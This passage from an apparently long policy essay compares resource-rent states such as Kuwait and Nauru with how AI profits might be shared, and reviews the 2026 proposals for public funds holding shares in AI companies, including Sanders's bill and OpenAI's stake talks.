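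In November, 60 economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, urged the government to adopt the 25 percent tax or something similar. The Point's *All gas, no consensus* (2026) reports that the Greens wanted an export tax in return for their votes on the reservation bill. Labor did not need their votes because the opposition chose not to block the bill. It passed on 27 November, and The Straits Times' *Australian Parliament passes government plan to reserve 20% of LNG* (2026) reports that exporters must set aside up to 20 percent of production from 2028. Western Australia, which has its own 15 percent rule, is exempt.

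The reservation scheme raises no revenue. If it lowers gas prices, it will share some of the rent with Australians in proportion to the gas they use, so a fertilizer factory will gain far more than a pensioner in a small apartment. The Greens and several independents are still demanding the export tax, and Albanese has not changed his position on it.

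## Kuwait and Nauru: countries that lived on resource income

Australia's mining tax raised too little to support anyone. Kuwait, a monarchy on the Persian Gulf, has supported its citizens from oil since the 1950s. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, lived on phosphate for roughly three decades. In both countries most citizens came to depend on the state for a living, and their income had little to do with what their work would have earned on an open market. They are the closest precedents for the future people fear from AI, in which labor is worth almost nothing.

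### How Kuwait pays its citizens

Oil supplies more than 90 percent of Kuwait's government revenue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate*. The state levies no personal income tax and pays no regular dividend. Citizens receive most of their share of the oil money as salaries.

About 80 percent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which pays 40 to 60 percent more than comparable private jobs for shorter hours, according to the IMF's *Kuwait* (2026). The public wage bill is over 31 percent of GDP, and subsidies for electricity, water and fuel cost another 7 percent. The state owns around 95 percent of the land and gives families plots or houses with interest-free loans. This costs about 4 percent of GDP a year, including the money the state could have made by selling the land. Some of this money reaches foreigners who work for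 the state or use subsidized power, but the total of 42 percent of GDP is far more than the 5 to 10 percent that land rent might supply in the United States.

These channels share the money unevenly. The electricity subsidy alone cost 5.5 percent of GDP in 2024. An equal split among 5 million residents would give each about $1,760 a year, but a family that cools a large villa receives several times as much as one in a small apartment. More than 105,000 families are waiting for a house. Young people also wait for government jobs, and the World Bank's *Kuwait*, published in April 2026, puts youth unemployment at 15.1 percent, nearly seven times the overall rate. The IMF expects the wage bill to reach 45 percent of GDP by 2050 if the state keeps hiring at its present pace.

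The emir, Kuwait's ruler, occasionally gives out cash. In January 2011, days after protesters drove Tunisia's president from power, the emir announced 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. The official reason was a set of national anniversaries.

### Borrowing from future generations

Kuwait also has the world's oldest sovereign wealth fund, which dates from 1953, according to Oxford Business Group's *Resilient model*. The Kuwait Investment Authority now runs it in two parts. The General Reserve Fund receives the oil revenue and pays for the budget, while the Future Generations Fund invests savings for the long term. The IMF estimates their combined assets at 640 percent of GDP, or about $1 trillion, at the end of 2025.

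Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund holds about $1 trillion, which is well over $600,000 for each of the country's roughly 1.5 million citizens. Norway's fund holds a little over $400,000 per resident. If Kuwait spent 3 percent of its fund each year, as Norway aims to do, that would provide $30 billion, or roughly $20,000 per citizen. This is about two fifths of what the Kuwaiti government spends.

In the year to March 2026, Kuwait's government took in 16.5 billion dinars and spent 23.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). The deficit was about $23 billion, and only the last month of that year fell within the war between the United States and Iran. The war closed off the Strait of Hormuz, and Kuwait has no pipeline around it. Its oil exports had stopped completely by April, according to the World Bank, and were still far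 below normal in mid-August.

Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026) reports that on 1 September the government allowed itself to borrow from the Future Generations Fund. Each year it can borrow up to the fund's average return over the previous five audited years, and its total debt to the fund can reach at most 10 percent of the fund's net assets. If the fund held the whole $1 trillion and earned 5 percent, the government could borrow $50 billion a year and reach the debt limit in two years.

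Emergencies are a good reason to have savings, and these limits would leave at least nine tenths of the fund untouched. But the emir and the cabinet can change the limits themselves, because they now make the laws without a parliament. They could also cancel the loans, which under the decree requires only a law. In Alaska, legislators would need the voters' approval to spend the fund's principal.

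### Who gets no share

About 70 percent of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, and they fill the vast majority of private-sector jobs, including building houses, staffing shops and looking after citizens' children. A migrant's right to stay normally depends on an employer's sponsorship, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Migrants benefit from cheap electricity, but they have no claim to state housing or the emir's grants and almost no chance of becoming citizens. Alaska, by contrast, pays its dividend to newcomers after one full calendar year of residence.

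Tens of thousands of stateless people, known as Bidun, live in Kuwait without the benefits of citizenship, though many of their families have been there for generations.

Since 2024 Kuwait's government has withdrawn citizenship from many thousands of people, who can lose benefits as a result. In August 2026 naturalized citizens lost the right to vote or stand for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the same changes widen the grounds for revoking citizenship. If a state pays its citizens well and most residents are not citizens, it saves money each time it narrows who qualifies for citizenship.

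### Kuwait without a parliament

Kuwaitis elected their first National Assembly in 1963, and for decades it was the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Its members could question ministers and vote down laws, and they often used these powers to protect or increase benefits. After the government's authority to borrow lapsed in 2017, they refused for years to renew it.

Emir Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah dissolved the assembly in May 2024, weeks after an election, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had done much the same in 1976 and 1986. In March 2025 the government issued the borrowing law that the assembly had refused to pass.

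In September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeals court sentenced five former members to between one and three years in prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). It convicted twelve others without sentencing them. The charges included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers, and many of the cases concerned social media posts.

Kuwaitis have kept most of their material benefits since losing their parliament. Officials have begun to link civil servants' allowances to performance and are considering higher energy prices, and the IMF wants the deficit to shrink by about 1 percent of GDP a year. Some of these changes would probably make Kuwait's finances sounder. But citizens who disagree can no longer vote against them, and complaining in public is risky.

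### How Nauru spent its phosphate

Much of Nauru once consisted of phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer. Britain, Australia and New Zealand mined it for decades and sold it cheaply to their own farmers. Nauru became independent in 1968, bought the mines and took them over in 1970. Phosphate prices then rose steeply, and for a few years Nauruans were, on average, among the richest people in the world. They paid no income tax, and the state employed most of them and provided free health care and schooling. As in Kuwait, foreigners did much of the hard work, including the mining.

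Nauruans knew that the phosphate would run out. How much can a country in that position safely spend? Suppose it receives R a year for n years and can earn a real return of r on its savings. The most it can spend every year forever is

R × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^n).

With 30 years of mining left and a return of 3 percent, the country can spend 59 percent of its income and has to save the rest. With ten years left, it can spend only 26 percent.

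Nauru saved phosphate income in a trust that was worth about A$1.3 billion in 1991, by a commonly cited estimate. Spending 3 percent of it a year would have provided A$39 million, or about A$3,900 for each of roughly 10,000 residents. This was far less than they were used to living on, so Nauru would have had to cut back even if it had managed the trust perfectly.

Nauru's trust had shrunk to about A$138 million by 2002. Governments kept spending as phosphate income fell, borrowing against the trust's property. The trust owned a 52-story office tower in Melbourne and hotels around the Pacific, and the state ran an airline that lost money for years. Fraudsters took tens of millions of dollars. In 1993 Nauru helped finance a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which famously closed within weeks, but the continuing deficits and debts did far more damage. The public saw few reliable accounts,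 which made the losses hard to stop.

In 2004 lenders seized the Melbourne tower and other properties, and in 2005 they took the airline's last jet. The national bank failed, and many people could not withdraw their savings. Mining had stripped most of the island down to jagged rock that nobody could farm.

Nauru looked for other sources of income. In the 1990s it licensed hundreds of offshore banks that existed only on paper, and criminals used them to launder money. From 2001 Australia paid it to hold asylum seekers. In 2025 it agreed to take in people whom Australia wanted to remove, for A$408 million upfront and about A$70 million a year after that. In effect, the state again has an income that depends more on its territory and sovereignty than on its people's work.

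In 2015 Nauru set up a new trust with foreign donors on its board, and the country may not withdraw money from it until 2033. Neighboring Kiribati had exhausted its phosphate by 1979 but still has a fund worth more than A$1 billion, so Nauru's collapse was not inevitable for a small, poor island.

### Does oil make governments worse?

Political scientists have long argued that resource income weakens the bond between rulers and their people. A government that lives on income tax gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed, and it has to persuade them to pay. Taxpayers can demand a say in government in return. A government that lives on oil needs only the wells, a few engineers to run them and enough soldiers to guard them. It can use the oil money to buy off or repress opponents.

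The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that oil states had become 50 percent more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

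Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can confuse oil with history. The Al-Sabah family ruled Kuwait for about two centuries before anyone found oil there. If researchers compare Kuwait with Denmark, they may blame oil for a difference that already existed. One remedy is to estimate

democracy = a + b × oil income + other factors,

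where each country has its own a, which captures everything about it that does not change. The estimate of b then depends on whether a country becomes less democratic than its own average when its oil income rises. Haber and Menaldo used data going back as far as 1800 and compared countries with their own past. They found no sign that growing reliance on resources led to autocracy, and in some tests it went with more democracy.

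Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept much of the oil profit for most of that period, before governments in the Middle East and elsewhere took control of their oil in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross allowed the relationship between oil and democracy to change around 1980, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil did harm democracy afterwards. The economist Kevin Tsui reached a similar result in 2011 from the timing of oil discoveries. He found that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly Kuwait's reserves, left a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy 30 years later.

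The later studies provide better evidence of a moderate link between oil and autocracy. Oil seems mostly to have helped existing autocrats stay in power while other countries became democratic. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies.

Norway fits that pattern, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It has also always relied on its taxpayers, who still supply far more of its budget than the fund does, so a Norwegian government that neglected schools would soon lose tax revenue. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage resource wealth well, but not whether one survives when the state no longer needs its people's work.

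Some autocrats share resource income with their people. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one man for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had faced an armed uprising in the 1970s. The emir's 2011 grant in Kuwait would also fit this explanation.

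### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the theory to AI. In their view, governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can remove them from power. If AI does the work, governments will collect taxes from AI companies and have no financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might even fall behind one that did not.

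Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the oil version. An oil state still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines might do all these jobs. AI surveillance and drones could also make a revolt hopeless, which would remove the threat that made Oman's rulers generous. Oil's owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy because oil runs out, but AI does not run out. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats as unlikely but extreme a similar outcome in which AI concentrates the economy so much that democratic institutions break.

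On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway and the Congo because the countries differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of institutions. That criticism is fair and applies to most pairs of countries, including Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The same reader doubted that AI would stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

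Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, question the economic logic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value much, above all the elderly. Each wealthy person pays taxes because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, not because he or she wants to. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why such an arrangement could not last, though they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee.

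The example of pensioners only partly supports their case. Pensioners have votes, most paid taxes for decades, and the workers who support them expect to need the same support in old age. If a few owners of AI paid for everyone else, they would not expect to need that support themselves. Disabled people who have never worked are a closer comparison. Rich countries support them, but often meagerly, and the group is small enough that other taxpayers barely notice the cost.

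Kuwait is stronger evidence that people can receive an income without being needed for production. Its private economy could not run without migrants, who have no political power and no share in the oil. Citizens contribute much less to that economy but receive oil income because the law recognizes them as members of the state. Trammell and Patel argue more generally that people can hold power without being needed for production. Landlords are an existing example, since courts enforce their claim to rent even though they did not make the land.

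But a legal claim is less secure when the institutions that enforce it are weak. Alaska's governor halved the dividend with one veto, although residents could still vote and sue. Kuwaitis have not been able to do either to challenge the emir's decisions about parliament, and some who criticized the authorities are in prison or abroad.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Unlike Kuwait's oil, AI companies can move abroad to escape a high tax. A government that depends on AI profits might therefore be weaker than an oil state and have to please the companies to keep them.

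AI has a more hopeful starting point than oil did. Most oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, while the companies that now lead in AI are mostly in the United States, which has long had elections and courts. Research on oil suggests that starting with such institutions helps a great deal, but it offers little evidence about what happens if the change takes 10 years and machines also replace the police and the army.

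In Kuwait a single state company sells the oil, so whoever controls the government controls the income. A land tax would instead come from millions of homeowners, farmers and firms, who could protest, vote or refuse to pay. Their power to resist would make the tax harder to introduce, as Britain's landowners showed in 1909, but the government would still need the cooperation of much of the public. The public would lose that protection if a few companies came to own most of the land.

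## Proposals of 2026 for public funds that own AI companies

Kuwait pays its citizens with money from oil that the state owns. No state owns the AI industry, so a government that wants to share AI profits must first acquire a claim on them. In 2026 politicians and companies in the United States and Britain proposed several ways to do this, often comparing AI with oil.

### Sanders's bill to take half of the shares

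Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the largest plan on 18 June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time tax on big AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies that sell at least $200 million a year of AI services, computing infrastructure, data centers or advanced robotics. Each would owe half of its equity 90 days after the bill became law. A company with 100 shares could pay by issuing 100 new ones to the fund, for which it would receive no money. Its existing shareholders would then own half of the company.

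A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats are for representatives of labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission is supposed to block company decisions that harm the public, which goes far beyond what Norway's fund does. Norway's fund owns a little over 2 percent of European shares (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), so it cannot run the companies it invests in.

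Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its market value to the Treasury for direct payments, health care, education and housing. The summary does not specify how the money would be split between cash and services, a question that has divided Alaska since 2016.

The bill is unlikely to pass. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If a later Congress passed it, courts would have to decide whether this "excise tax" is a direct tax, which Congress must apportion among the states, or a taking that requires compensation.

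Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, also within 90 days, so that the public owns part of the AI business only. Dividing a company's value between the two would be difficult. If a company worth $3 trillion assigns $2 trillion of its value to AI, the public gets $1 trillion, compared with $500 billion if it assigns $1 trillion. Australia's mining companies faced a similar choice when they divided their profit between the mine and the railway.

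### Shares that companies offer or the government negotiates

President Trump prefers voluntary deals. His administration has taken stakes in the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries, in US Steel and in several companies that mine rare earths or build quantum computers, according to Zuckerman. The government acquired its 10 percent of Intel in 2025 in exchange for grants it had already promised, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government keeps any gains, and residents receive no payment.

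OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* similarly proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The Irish Times reported in July that the company was in early talks to give the US government 5 percent of its shares (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). OpenAI wanted other AI companies to do the same, according to Axios (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

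Who would control the shares and who would be paid had not been decided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI and capital accounts for individuals. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, the government had no legal mechanism for giving Americans the shares as of June.

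In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both deny having discussed a stake in that company.

### Britain's scarce grid connections

Britain cannot copy either American approach because it has no AI company comparable in size to the American ones. The New Statesman argues that Britain therefore cannot even start the American debate. Liam Byrne, a senior Labour member of parliament, instead proposes charging AI companies for things they need from Britain.

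In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) calls for a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, built on Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund. It would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. Grid connections are the clearest example of a scarce asset. Britain has at least 500 data centers, another 315 projects have applied for connections, and Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

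Suppose a data center would earn £100 million a year above its costs and the state could connect it to the grid five years early. At a 5 percent discount rate, the earlier connection is worth about £433 million to the owner, so the state could ask for shares worth up to that amount. This income resembles land rent more than AI profit, because it comes from a particular place on the grid. It would shrink as Britain built more power lines, and a government that profited from the queue for connections would have less reason to shorten it.

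Byrne presents the fund as a chance to avoid repeating Britain's mistake with North Sea oil, when it spent the revenue while Norway saved its own. As of September, the fund was his own proposal and not government policy (Politics Home's *Senior Labour MP Says UK Must Not Repeat North Sea Oil Mistakes* (2026)).

### Auctioning permits for robots and computing power

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes that the government collect income from AI without owning companies. The government would limit the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits for them and pay out the revenue. Companies could otherwise keep building these machines, so the limit makes them scarce and the permits earn rent much as land does.

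Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year to own and run, including a normal return on the investment, and companies have enough work for 50 million robots to each do $50,000 worth a year. If the government auctions 50 million permits, companies will pay up to $30,000 a year for each. The auction raises $1.5 trillion a year, or about $4,400 for each of 340 million people. The permits also protect wages, because they raise the most a company would pay a worker who competes with the robot from $20,000 to $50,000 a year.

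Limiting robot permits to raise revenue reduces output. If the government issued 100 million permits and the last robot did work worth $30,000, permits would sell for only $10,000 each and raise $1 trillion. A government that wants the most revenue would therefore stop at 50 million. Each of the next 50 million robots would have added at least $10,000 a year more than it cost, so the limit would lose at least $500 billion of output a year. A land tax doesn't have this problem because it leaves every site available.

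Companies could escape limits on computing power more easily than limits on robots. A bank in Chicago can use a data center in Canada, but a robot that cleans a Chicago hospital has to be in the hospital. Permits for computing power would therefore need agreements with other countries, or a charge on AI services bought from abroad.

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office promises everyone more than $1,000 a year. Paying out 5 percent of $7 trillion in cash would meet that promise, giving each of 340 million people $1,029. But 5 percent is Alaska's withdrawal rate, which has left that state's fund little room for inflation. At 4 percent the payment would be about $820, and at Norway's 3 percent it would be about $620.

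The table shows what stakes of different sizes would pay at 4 percent. It uses the $14 trillion total value implied by Sanders's estimate, a June valuation of $850 billion for OpenAI, and the $60 billion that Trump says the government has made on Intel.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every company in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $820 |
| 5 percent of the same companies | $700 billion | $82 |
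| The gain Trump claims on Intel | $60 billion | $7 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $5 |

Even the Sanders fund would pay a family of four about $3,300, a tenth of the poverty line. If land and natural resources earned 5 percent of national income and the government collected all of it, each person could receive $4,400, more than five times what the fund would pay per person.

The payment would reach the one-person poverty line of $15,650 if the fund grew 19-fold, to about $133 trillion. That would take 31 years if the fund's value grew by 10 percent a year after inflation and payments, and 16 years at 20 percent. The companies would then be worth about $266 trillion, almost nine times the current yearly output of the United States. Such a value is plausible only if AI makes the economy much larger, which is also when people would most need the money.

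The fund would also need cash to pay out. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their money instead of paying company dividends, so the commission might have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, the public's half of each company would fall to a quarter after about 14 years. The payments could keep rising if share prices rose faster than that, but the public would lose the votes Sanders wants it to have.

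Present shareholders would pay for the fund. A $7 trillion fund would take half of everyone's shares in the covered companies and give each resident a claim worth about $20,600. If Americans owned all the shares, anyone with less than about $41,000 in them would gain. Most people would, because share ownership is extremely concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that its Gini coefficient in the United States is above 0.9, on a scale from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss, which would increase the average American's gain.

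### Do AI profits resemble oil rent?

Norway and Alaska owned their oil before companies developed it, so the companies never had a claim to all of the profit. Sanders argues that the public has a similar claim on AI because companies built it from the collective knowledge of humanity. This is close to Thomas Paine's argument that farmers owed a ground-rent for land they had not created. But Sanders's argument does not explain why the public's share should be half, or why only Americans should receive the payments when people all over the world wrote the text that trained the models.

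AI companies' rent is also much harder to identify. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to train a model that earns $12 billion the next year, after running costs, and is then obsolete. If investors need a 10 percent return, $11 billion of that income covers their investment and return, and the remaining $1 billion is rent. An outsider who looked only at the second year would see a very profitable company.

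Investors do not know whether any rent will be left. Zuckerman writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to turn a profit, taking in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions. Competition could keep profits low even if AI is very useful. The Republican chairs of two US House committees wrote in a November report that American startups and large companies are adopting cheap Chinese models that anyone can download (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

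AI share prices have risen because investors expect the companies to earn rent in the future. Alaska's royalties came from oil that had already been sold, but the value of a fund's $7 trillion of AI shares would depend on rent that investors only expect. If share prices fell, Sanders's office says, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." The government could not lose money on shares it received for free, but payments to residents would fall with the share price.

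A public fund that keeps its AI shares is more like the Norwegian state's direct stakes in oil fields and in Equinor than like Norway's wealth fund, which turned oil income into shares in thousands of other companies. To copy the wealth fund, it would have to gradually sell AI shares and buy others, which would leave it with fewer votes in AI companies and less of the gain if AI took over the economy.

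### Whether taking shares would deter investment

Critics told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them to move abroad. A true one-time tax has a limited effect on investment. Once a company has handed over half its shares, anyone who buys newly issued shares at the market price can expect the full return on that money, as long as they believe the government will not take more shares.

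However, the tax applies to every new AI company when its yearly sales reach $200 million, so a startup's investors know about it in advance. If they put up the $10 billion in the earlier example and the fund takes half the company before the $12 billion arrives, they get back only $6 billion, so they would not invest. Norway avoids this result by refunding most of what oil companies invest. If a public fund paid half the training cost in return for half the income, the investors would put in $5 billion and get back $6 billion, the same 20 percent return as before.

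A startup could also avoid the tax by keeping its sales below $200 million, selling itself to a foreign company or starting abroad. The bill still taxes a company that moves offshore if its managers remain in the United States or most of its shareholders stay the same, but its offshore rules do little about companies that form elsewhere. An oil company cannot move its oil field, but AI researchers can leave and build a competing model. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a public stake in OpenAI would not have included a share of Anthropic.

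Growiec and colleagues describe Garman's alternative, in which large companies contribute part of their market value to a public fund in proportion to their sales in the country. A company that made 40 percent of its sales in the United States would owe shares on 40 percent of its value, wherever it had its headquarters. It could avoid contributing only by giving up its American customers, which would be much harder than moving its headquarters.

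### A regulator that owns the companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company grows, so it may be less willing to restrict the company. Axios made this point about OpenAI's offer, since the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want government shareholders partly to protect themselves from regulation and competition.

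The conflict between public safety and financial returns grows with the size of the stake. If limiting a dangerous model lowered share prices by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion. The Sanders fund would lose $700 billion if the whole industry fell by that much, and each person's payment would drop by about $82 a year. Its commissioners would have to weigh this loss against public safety, because the bill requires them to promote both safety and financial solvency.

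Owning the companies could also make a government unwilling to let them fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the bill would give the government both major control over the companies and a strong incentive to keep them from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from the ordinary budget, and it would face pressure from hundreds of millions of people whose payments depended on the companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization.

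A state can both own a company and regulate it. Norway owns most of Equinor, and a separate state agency inspects its platforms for safety. But Norway took decades to build that system, and inspectors know far more about what makes an oil platform dangerous than anyone knows about the most capable AI models. Nonvoting shares would reduce the conflict between owning and regulating AI companies by preventing officials from steering them, although the government would still profit from their growth.

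### Insurance against losing wages

The best argument for public shares, as for Norway's AI holdings, is that they pay most if wages disappear. Growiec and colleagues summarize Korinek and Lockwood's argument that broad ownership of AI companies is insurance against an unknown future. If the $7 trillion fund became ten times as valuable because AI replaced most workers, it could pay each person about $8,200 a year. If AI fell short of expectations and the shares lost 80 percent of their value, the payment would be about $165 a year, but most people would still have wages.

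Public ownership of AI companies fails as insurance if competition eliminates their profits. Norway's fund reduces this risk by also owning companies that use AI. If equipment eventually earns almost all income, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund should own chips, data centers and robots instead of companies that mainly develop models. The Sanders bill includes these industries, but a deal limited to OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out many companies that make the equipment.

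Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund receives its share of a company's dividends wherever the company does business or moves. If an AI company moved its profit from California to Ireland, the United States would lose tax revenue, but a fund that owned half the company would still own half the profit. Public ownership does not help if the researchers leave for a new company, but it removes much of the incentive for the kind of profit shifting that mining companies use.

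Growiec and colleagues add that payments from shares grow automatically with the economy's capital. A basic income funded by taxes grows only if the government raises it, and wealthy owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases.

### Cash, public funds or individual shares

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines that produce their income. Cash gives the least, because people can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies but have no say as owners. A public fund gives somewhat more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder. Individual shareholdings give more still, because people vote their own shares and receive dividends directly.

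A deliberately extreme proposal would have each citizen own some equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down, much as workers can stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building such switches into important infrastructure would be very risky.

People could use a cash payment to buy shares, so giving them shares instead needs a further justification. Trammell and Ho offer three: people used to living on wages may save too little, a few owners with armies of machines would be a danger to everyone else, and large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. The danger from concentrated ownership is the most convincing, because each person who sells their shares bears only a tiny part of the harm. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to sell or accumulate the shares they receive, because inequality would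 otherwise return.

The ranking is less clear in practice. Each of 340 million shareholders would have almost no influence on a company, and few would study how to vote. Trammell and Ho accept that a fund under democratic control could give citizens more power over companies by voting all their shares together. But citizens would have that power only if the government stayed democratic. Kuwait's rulers now decide, without a parliament, how much to borrow from the national fund. If people held shares in their own names, a government would at least have to take them from millions of owners.

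By this measure, the Sanders fund offers more collective control than any other 2026 proposal, and Trump Accounts would offer individual ownership, though mainly to children. The AI Futures Project's permits would pay cash but would also let the government decide how many machines the economy can have.

### What polls show

About seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 Verasight survey agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Patrick Schena, who studies such funds, reports the result in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). He paraphrases the question and does not give the sample size, so the figure suggests broad support but is not a precise measure.

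This sign of support also came before any serious campaign against the idea. Australia's mining companies helped make a tax on their profits a political liability with only weeks of advertising. AI companies could afford far more advertising, and they could tell people with retirement savings that the fund would take half of their AI shares.

British polling is better evidence of the worry behind such proposals than of support for any one of them. In a May 2026 survey by King's College London, which Byrne cites, 65 percent of the public thought wealthy investors and large companies would get most of AI's economic benefits, and 7 percent thought society would share them fairly. Byrne also quotes the American think tank Third Way, which attributes opposition to data centers mainly to distrust of large corporations and government. That distrust could help a politician who wants to take shares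 from AI companies, but it would also make voters wary of the officials who would manage the shares.
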